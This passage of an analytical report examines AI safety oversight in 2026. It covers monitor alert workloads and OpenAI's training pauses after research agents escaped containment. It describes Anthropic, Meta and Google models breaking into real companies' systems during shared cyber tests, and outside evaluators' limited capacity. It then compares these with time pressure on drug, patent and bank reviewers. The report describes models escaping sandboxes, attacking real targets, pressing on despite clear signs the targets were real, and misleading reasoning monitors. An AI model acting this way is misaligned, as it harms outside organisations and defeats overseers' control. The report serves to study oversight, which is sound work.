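Reviewers also need spare time because alerts don't arrive evenly. Suppose two people are always on duty and the monitor sends 28.8 false alerts a day at random times. Reviewing them takes only 30% of the pair's time, but about four alerts a day arrive while both people are busy and so miss the 30-minute deadline. False alerts would probably also come in bursts, because agents working on similar tasks can set off a monitor in the same way.

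Under OpenAI's rule, a serious alert that misses the deadline should lead to a pause. An overloaded team would then interrupt harmless research, which is safer than letting a dangerous run continue. But frequent interruptions would pressure reviewers to dismiss alerts after a quick look, or managers to make the monitor less sensitive.

Automated investigators can remove much of this work. If they correctly dismissed 95% of the false alarms in the last row of the table, people would review about 14 a day instead of 288. The investigators might also dismiss some real incidents, so people would still have to check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

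A better-behaved model doesn't necessarily reduce reviewers' workload. OpenAI reports that in tests based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. If Astra behaves as well in ordinary use, nearly all the alerts about it will be false, and reviewers may find it harder to stay attentive.

OpenAI shares some of the work of reviewing Astra's actions with customers. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. A task run through the developer interface simply stops. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Users can draw on their knowledge of what they asked for when reviewing an action, but they also want the task finished and may approve an action they don't understand.

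### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI also temporarily cut the number of systems it had to watch. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped using frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet through tools, then decided job by job which could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

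In the illustrative example, pausing half the agents would halve the false alarms and give reviewers more spare time. They would lose that extra time when the agents restart, so a pause has a lasting benefit only if the company uses it to improve its monitoring or make the systems safer. In August, OpenAI did both by extending its monitors, strengthening its research environments, and moving staff to safety and security work.

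The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports OpenAI's claim that this time a monitor detected the incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, so stopping the model may have been harder than detecting the incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause with a different set of incidents, but TechSpot notes that OpenAI's report links it to the escape on 20 September.

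The September pause lasted 11 days and covered internal use of frontier models as well as their training. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, in environments described in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. An agent without internet access can do less damage if a monitor misses something, although OpenAI had also intended to keep the July agents offline.

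The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood had found a weakness that could have let hundreds of agents' actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but in October the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

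Both training pauses had ended by December 2026, and there appear to have been no reports of another. OpenAI was still training frontier models under the new restrictions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over 80 alleged incidents, which the state attributes to a culture that puts growth before safety. No court has tested that claim yet.

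California has very little capacity to check such monitoring itself. Its law requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, usually every three months, but Transformer found that a single adviser reviews the reports. Much of the outside checking therefore depends on agreements with OpenAI. METR signed one in November to assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR is one of the few outside teams that several developers share, and this agreement adds to its workload.

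## Anthropic in 2026: outside testers, paused tests and reassigned engineers

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had started looking for such cases after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing old test runs on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. They identified the three incidents the next day.

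In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but the test machines were online, and the model attacked real systems it found there. In the most serious case, four runs of one test led models to the same company, where they reached a database of real customer or business records. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

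The test environment belonged to Irregular, the security company that also worked with the British institute on token budgets. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it until the review.

### What Anthropic checked, and what it missed

Anthropic was already monitoring the coding agents its staff used. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this monitoring overlooked evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but usually automated reviewers only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. Like OpenAI, it had presumably trusted the test environments to be sealed.

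A small random sample of runs would probably not have included any of these incidents. The July review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model attacked real systems. A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Random sampling would have been much more likely to catch the Hugging Face attack, because it had hundreds of participants.

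Checking the test environment would have taken much less work than reading more transcripts. The open connection was presumably there in every run of an affected test, whether or not the model used it. Someone could have found the fault before the first run by trying to reach the internet from a test machine. Anthropic lists this check among several that could have prevented the incidents.

The July review also missed a case. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that it had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts quickly, and that the search left out some tests with internet access. Staff came across those tests in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another test built by Irregular.

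Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan that used little compute looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is some evidence that the method works, although the first scan could have missed incidents that left other traces.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by what the model writes there. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the recorded incidents, the ones that can block an action in real time caught the behaviour reliably. But the ones that review the reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case of misbehaviour, by Mythos 5, because they treated as true the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated.

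In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It now thinks that Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

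Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release audits. None of its cyber tests had combined a task with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the setting was real. A sealed environment would have prevented the break-ins, but the tests would still not have covered this combination.

### One supplier and four developers

Irregular was also testing models for other developers. By 7 August, OpenAI and Meta had confirmed incidents in its tests. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular would not say whether any other client was affected. Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service after Irregular's error gave the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) identifies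 the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questions whether Meta's containment and monitoring were adequate.

Google followed on 18 September, confirming that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May during another Irregular test. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case, the fictional company in the test had the same name as a real one. Google told the news agency AFP that the model stopped on its own all three times, and the company doesn't regard the incidents as misalignment, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

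Irregular says that all four developers' cases were the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one faulty test environment is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories each losing control of a model would be a problem with their models. The argument is right about how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why some of them carried on when they saw signs that their targets were real.

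The scope of the fault is also unclear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real web address. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the matching name can't account for all of them. The open connection was common to all three. Irregular's account doesn't give the total number of attacks on real systems. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like one, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

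In early August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test run by the institute itself, not Irregular. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### What sharing a tester saves, and what it risks

Developers have good reason to share a testing company like Irregular, because each would otherwise have to build simulated networks before its own staff could run the same tests. Irregular's more advanced tests simulate a whole organisation's network and take a model through a multi-stage attack. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on several models and returns the results in 48 to 72 hours.

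Suppose such a test takes 20 days to build and one test in twenty has a serious fault. Four developers that each build their own spend 80 days in total. There is an 18.5% chance that at least one of the four tests is faulty, but only a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four are. If the developers share a single test, they spend 20 days in total, but there is a 5% chance that all four are using a faulty test.

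On average, 0.2 developers run a faulty test under either arrangement. Sharing saves 60 days but makes the faults occur together. If the supplier spent ten of those days on extra checks that caught half of all faults, the average would fall to 0.1, and sharing would be safer while still saving 50 days. That benefit depends on someone using the saved time for checking, which is hard when each developer wants results within three days.

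A shared fault is also harder to notice, because four developers using the same faulty test may get results that agree, whereas with different tests they could compare one developer's strange results with the other three. Irregular says that harmful runs made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and usually went wrong late, after hundreds of steps. Most monitoring tools were little help, because they flag the attacks a cyber test requires as well as those it prohibits.

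A shared supplier can also spread a correction as quickly as an error. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular notified the other developers before the end of the month. Google says it learned about its cases from May this way, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. With four separate suppliers, the other developers would have known from Anthropic's discovery that they should look for similar incidents, but not where to look.

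### Engineers moved in April, tests paused in July

Anthropic moved many of its staff into security work well before it discovered the incidents, starting in early April, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. About 150 product engineers went to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because its staff were using so many autonomous agents.

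While this lasted, the company gave up most new product features and some training research. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic has not published an estimate of what it lost because of the delay.

The extra capacity did not prevent the incidents, because very little of it went to evaluations. Staff instead reduced access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters and tightened the isolation of internal workloads. This work was valuable, but a few days spent checking suppliers' test environments would probably have prevented more harm than the last few days spent on systems that 150 engineers were already improving.

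In April, Anthropic also stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are the tasks and scoring rules it uses to train models by trial and error. It had been producing them faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers examined every environment, but a person had to judge each one they flagged, and faults were accumulating.

During that month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use. Some tasks were broken, and others rewarded a model for cheating. Anthropic returned the flagged environments to use only after repairing them. It later found that some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so there were probably more faulty environments than it repaired.

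To see what such faults can do, researchers trained a model on 80 environments where Anthropic knew that models could cheat or had already cheated. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. A normal training run contains mostly sound environments, so the experiment can't establish how much the faulty tenth contributed to the July incidents. But it shows that a person checking training tasks may prevent problems that testers would otherwise have to find later.

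After discovering the incidents, Anthropic paused some of its testing and training. The table shows what it stopped during the year and what had resumed by 31 August.

| What Anthropic stopped | When | Position on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most new product features | From April | Most reassigned teams had met the criteria for returning |
| Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month from April | Over, with faulty environments returned after repair |
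| Its own cyber evaluations | Briefly from 23 July | Resumed with new monitoring |
| Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | From late July | Resumed under new rules for testers |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks after the incidents | Most training resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor |

Anthropic told Axios that it paused training environments to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). If an agent tries to escape a test, the monitor blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its slower monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, to most other internal use of its strongest agents. OpenAI used its own pauses that month for similar work.

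Unlike pausing a product feature, pausing a test means the company learns less about its models in the meantime. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, one day after it announced that outside cyber evaluations had resumed. Outside testers may therefore have had less time than usual with the model, whose cyber abilities were among the main reasons to test it.

### Who can supply outside testing

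Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Most specialise, so a developer that needs one kind of test may find only a few suppliers. SecureBio tests what models know about biology, Irregular tests their cyber abilities, and Apollo Research studies whether they deceive the people overseeing them.

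METR is among the best-known outside testers, and it is small for the amount of work it has accepted. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that it had 20 employees in March 2024. By the summer of 2026, it had run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and had also worked with British, American and European public bodies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

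METR's commitments then began to overlap. From mid-August to late October, it studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It also agreed to investigate the four hacking incidents, initially for eight weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this was a separate project. In November, METR also took on the OpenAI training run.

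Other evaluators get little time with a model. AEF-1, a voluntary standard, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five for GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio received four after reducing the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside teams often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

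Amar Ujala counted 44 major models in a period with about 230 weekdays. A biology team that tested one model at a time for 20 days each could have tested 11 of them, so testing all 44 would have taken four such teams. If each test took four days, one team could have tested them all. Astra surely needed a full biology test, though many of the other models presumably didn't.

### The promises of September 2026

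Demand for outside evaluators rose sharply that September. Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would too. Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. At the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that commits each to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. An Illinois law will also require audits from 2028.

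If each of the six companies wanted an embedded team of only five people, together they would need 30 specialists, more than METR's entire staff in early 2024. An embedded evaluator also can't move between developers as easily as a team that tests finished models. Embedding allows deeper testing at a few companies but leaves fewer experts for everyone else.

The depth may be worth it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who see only the final model can't check whether a company monitors its internal agents or how it responds to warnings. Embedded evaluators also need to learn a company's systems only once, rather than before every release. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator,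 so it has an interest in this argument, but the events at OpenAI and Anthropic support it.

Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

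### More evaluators, and whether to trust them

More evaluators would allow longer tests, bring a wider range of techniques and make developers less dependent on any one evaluator. But each evaluator wouldn't necessarily get better terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A developer with more evaluators to choose from can more easily pick one that will accept four days for testing. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

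Outside evaluators may also lack independence. Accenture already had a business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and neither firm's announcement addressed the possible conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares such arrangements to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. The paper cites research on financial auditing which finds that such incentives bias auditors towards management.

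METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has other ties to them. It gets free use of their models and acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had finished.

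These ties have not stopped METR from criticising its partners. In November, it concluded that Anthropic's public Risk Report from August had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates, and such control over what an evaluator may publish could well do more damage than a shared office.

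Large contractors such as Booz Allen could supply more people, probably with fewer personal ties to the laboratories. Some White House officials and AI executives want alternatives to the existing safety groups for that reason. But a contractor without specialist experience would need time to gain it, or would have to hire people who have it. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably already had contact with the companies.

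Each new evaluator that tests models with reduced safeguards also needs a secure place to run them, and Irregular's experience shows that even a specialist can fail to secure one properly. Anthropic now asks such testers to cut off internet access by default, verify the cutoff before every evaluation, state clearly which targets are allowed and monitor each run as it happens. They can prepare much of this before a model arrives. But Anthropic also wants them to have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision, before the evaluation begins. If that takes a day, it uses between a third and half of the time Irregular usually has, unless the developer provides the model a day earlier.

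## Drug and patent reviewers working to deadlines

An AI tester who gets four days with a model seldom finds out what they would have learned in twenty days. Researchers can estimate the effect of time pressure on decisions at drug and patent offices, because these offices have decided many applications under time limits that changed at known dates.

### The deadlines of 1992

Drug companies need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. In the two decades before 1992, the agency had no deadline for its decisions. The median approval time was 29 months in 1987, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. Patients' groups and drug companies wanted faster decisions.

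Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA accepted deadlines and drug companies began paying for reviews. The fee for each application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million by 2016. The money helped the FDA hire more reviewers. Staff at its drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*).

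After a company submits its application, the FDA has six months to review a "priority" drug, one that treats a condition without a satisfactory therapy or significantly improves on existing drugs. The deadline for other drugs was 12 months until a 1997 law led to a 10-month limit. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it reviewed fewer than 90% of applications on time. A late application could no longer count towards that target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry with it.

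The median approval time fell to 17 months within two years of the act. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives averages of 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001. These times are longer than the deadlines, presumably because the FDA can send an application back to the company and review it again. The agency got its deadlines and extra money together, so it is hard to tell how much each sped up approvals.

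Approvals also began to bunch just before the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before 1992, the rate had been lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, a shift that is hard to explain by anything else.

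### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with other drugs. They found that the last-minute drugs were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons, or to need changes to their labels or manufacturing (Harvard News Office, 2008). FDA officials challenged the results in a letter to the journal that year. Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with different colleagues and data from a longer period.

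The 2012 study covers 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It counts an approval as last-minute if it came in the deadline month or the month before, and compares these drugs with all those approved earlier or later. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Problem after approval | Last-minute approvals compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
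| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning, the type used for serious risks | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs approved after 1995) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from a 50% increase in the odds to a thirtyfold increase. The last result could easily be due to chance.

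Last-minute drugs may also have been riskier to begin with. Reviewers can approve a straightforward application in month four, so the applications left in month six tend to be more difficult. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments, the company's experience and the year. They also compared last-minute approvals with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before deadlines existed. If difficult drugs always take about six months, the older drugs should have had just as many problems. The researchers report that this comparison supported their main result, although safety monitoring had since improved and may have caught more problems with the newer drugs.

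The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contains clear data errors and leaves out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and controlled for some of those differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the result, since the economists worked for the agency whose decisions were in question and Carpenter was defending his earlier finding. Because withdrawals are so rare, correcting the records of a few drugs could change the estimate a lot. The evidence that deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they made the approved drugs less safe.

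If the deadlines did cause harm, it may be because they left too little time for the last stage of the work. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the US health department, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors found that deadlines encouraged staff to rush to finish drug labels, which tell doctors the safe doses and which patients shouldn't take the drug. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its committees of outside experts on fewer drugs once it had deadlines. Reviewers could therefore correctly approve a drug and still put patients at risk, because they had no time to find out which other medicines make it dangerous.

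### Approvals before holidays

Reviewers also hurry when no rule requires it, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). The study covers 3,312 US drug applications approved since 1980, and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the others, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. US approvals were also about 45% more common in the last ten days or so of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

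Formal deadlines can't easily explain this. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in 300 days, the European agency in 210 and the Japanese one in 360, all counted from the date a company applies. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a rush to improve its annual figures should come then. Approvals also rose in the week before regional holidays, Thanksgiving in America and Lunar New Year in Asia, but not in regions that don't celebrate them. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break or a new period.

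In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year, although the American estimate is less certain. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more in the United States and 8% more in the EU. For drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving, the increase appeared only in the United States.

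Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked than other drugs, and the American results held after allowing for priority status and market size. Drugs whose deadlines should have fallen in December had no more adverse effects than others, so the problem seems to be linked to the actual approval date rather than to companies timing risky applications for a lenient December review. In the United States, when December's share of a year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reported adverse effects.

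These checks make it more likely that haste is the explanation, but they don't prove it. Anyone, including doctors and patients, can report an adverse effect, and a report doesn't establish that the drug caused it. The researchers also had no dates for rejections, so they couldn't tell whether hurried reviewers approved drugs they would otherwise have rejected, or approved the same drugs with worse instructions.

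Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and EU. The lower figure starts from 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse-effect reports for a typical drug. An extra 20% for each December drug adds about 18,500 reports, 7.6% of which involve a death. This calculation assumes that haste caused all the extra reports and that the drugs caused the deaths, so it only suggests the possible scale of the harm.

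### The same patent examiner with half the time

Patent examiners provide a cleaner test, because the US Patent Office cuts their time for each application when it promotes them. An examiner at grade GS-7 gets 19.7 hours for an application about compound tools, one of the simplest fields, and 45.1 hours for one about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex. At GS-14, an examiner gets 10.2 and 23.4 hours for the same kinds of application. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these cuts to measure what happens when examiners have less time, with records of 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners.

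Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of 8 to 15 examiners who cover the same technology, so promoted examiners don't systematically get better inventions. Frakes and Wasserman also compared examiners with themselves at earlier grades, so their results don't depend on whether the people who win promotion were always more generous. Because examiners reach each grade after different numbers of years, they could also separate the effects of promotion and experience.

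Patent examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. Their grant rate was 3.8 percentage points higher at pay grade GS-9 than at GS-7, and 18.6 points higher by GS-14. After allowing for years of experience, the total increase was about 10 points. The office granted 68% of all applications in the study.

The last two promotions also let examiners sign off some or all of their own work, which could make them more lenient. But the grant rate also rose after earlier promotions, when a senior colleague still had to review every decision. Frakes and Wasserman found no change in bonuses or work credits that would give promoted examiners a new reason to grant patents. Time is the most convincing explanation, though the study can't rule out every other effect of promotion.

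The evidence suggests that the grant rate rose because examiners approved more inventions they should have rejected, rather than because they wrongly rejected fewer. With less time, examiners found a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because an examiner may have to combine several earlier documents to show that an invention adds little to them. The inventions they approved were less likely to win patents in both Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar but the offices spend more on each application.

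The law determines which kind of mistake a hurried patent examiner makes. Examiners have to grant a patent unless they can explain why the application fails, so an unfinished search usually ends in a grant. If applicants instead had to prove that their invention was new, cutting the time per application might lead to more wrongful rejections.

An office can also use these results to compare examining more applications with spending longer on each. Suppose it has 1,000 hours, and an examiner with 20 hours for each application rejects 40% of them. The office can examine 50 applications and reject 20. With ten hours for each, it can examine 100. If the grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points, as Frakes and Wasserman found when time was roughly halved, the office will reject 21 to 30. The lighter review would therefore stop one to ten more bad patents, assuming that the office would otherwise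 have granted the other 50 unexamined and that all the rejections are correct and equally valuable. It would probably catch more of the easy cases but miss more of the obvious inventions that take hours to recognise as obvious.

### The cost of waiting

More careful reviews are not always worth the delay. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, points out that a strict drug regulator can deprive patients of useful treatments and discourage companies from developing new ones. It gives no estimate of how many people this harms. But the share of new drugs that reached the United States before any other country rose from 2–3% in the 1980s to 60% in 1998, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. Faster reviews were probably only part of the reason.

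Suppose a new drug will save 50 lives a month, but its label may contain a mistake that would kill 2,000 people. If another month of review raises the chance of catching the mistake by two percentage points, it saves 40 lives on average, but 50 people die because the drug is delayed. If it raises the chance by three points, it saves 60 lives, which is more than the delay loses. A regulator has only rough estimates of all these numbers, and the most useful one, how much an extra month of review would help, is probably the hardest to estimate.

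Regulators may also respond more to mistakes that others can see. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a missed deadline is obvious at once, whereas the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear. This favours quick approval. But patients who die while waiting for a drug are also hard to identify, so a regulator that worries mainly about scandals could be too slow.

None of the studies measures both sides of this trade-off. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues estimate only the harm from haste, and they acknowledge that if regulators are generally too strict, a hurried December review might be an improvement. But in that case, a regulator should relax its standards all year, since the time of year doesn't change a drug's risks or benefits.

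Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the rush. A regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. Or it could put drugs approved just before a holiday in a "holding tank" and check them again in January before companies could sell them. The second check would delay only a few drugs, by some weeks. It would also need staff in January, when reviewers have just finished a batch of work and may have more time.

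Frakes and Wasserman measured how examination time affects patent examiners' decisions, but that doesn't settle how much time would be best. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), they argue that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points. A final decision can already take several years, although an examiner spends only about 19 hours on each application. If the patent office doubled those hours without hiring anyone, it could decide only half as many applications a year, and the queue would grow.

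### Unfinished tests of AI systems

The patent result is probably the most useful one for AI testing. In most pre-release tests, a developer treats a model as safe enough in some respect unless testers find evidence that it isn't. Testers with less time will find less evidence, so more of the dangerous models will pass. OpenAI reversed this presumption for Astra by applying stricter security because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Under that rule, a shorter test is more likely to lead to unnecessary safeguards than to a missed danger. Developers that can't give testers more time could at least reverse the presumption for the worst risks.

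The drug studies suggest that a test's length is a poor measure of how rushed it was. An early drug approval may reflect a simple application, and a two-day AI test may be enough if the model quickly does something clearly dangerous. A ten-day test may be too short if the testers discover a promising attack on the ninth day. The shorter testing periods at OpenAI are worrying mainly if they stopped testers from finishing. Testers could show whether this happened by reporting which planned tests they dropped and whether they or the developer decided when to stop.

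If the last stage suffers most, AI developers should protect the time staff spend choosing safeguards, investigating strange results and writing instructions for users. These tasks depend on earlier results, so they tend to come just before a launch. Drafting the report before a model arrives, as the British institute does, should help, but staff can't investigate strange results until testing has produced them.

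A limited release followed by a second round of tests would work much like the holding tank. It would let some people benefit from a model while testers repeated any work they had rushed. The developer would have to set the date of the second round in advance and be willing to withdraw the model if that round went badly. The approach wouldn't work for a model with published weights.

Delaying a model can also prolong the use of a worse one. Mythos 5.2 left its weakened sandbox in far fewer tests than Mythos 5.1, so if Anthropic had tested it for another month before release, customers would have spent that month using a model more likely to break out. Developers can use this argument to justify almost any launch, and it holds only if the new model has no serious danger that the old one lacked. But testers who recommend a delay should consider what people will use in the meantime.

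The size of the effect in drug or patent offices is a poor guide to how much AI testers lose when they have less time. By the time the FDA starts its review, a company has usually spent five to ten years testing the drug on people, and its application can run to 100,000 pages. A hurried reviewer may misread that evidence, but outside AI testers have to produce much of their own evidence during the review, so if they lose a week, some of it will never be produced. The loss is therefore likely to be greater for AI. It would also be harder to measure, because developers often replace a model within months, while drugs stay on the market long enough for safety problems to come to light.

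## Bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve

Bank supervisors watch the same companies for years. They have much more freedom to divide their hours among them than drug and patent offices, which have to decide every application they accept. Economists can therefore study what happened when supervisors moved hours from many small banks to a few large ones.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own American banks. Regulation sets general rules, such as how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. Supervisors examine how a particular bank handles its risks and press its managers to correct weaknesses. Until the early 1990s, they relied mainly on a yearly review of the bank's loans and other assets. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes a later shift towards judging how well a bank controls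 its risks, through frequent meetings with its managers and analysis of its internal reports.

Supervisors give each company a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. When they find a problem, they usually begin with a private instruction to fix it. A bank that doesn't comply can face a public order, a fine, or limits on its growth and dividends.

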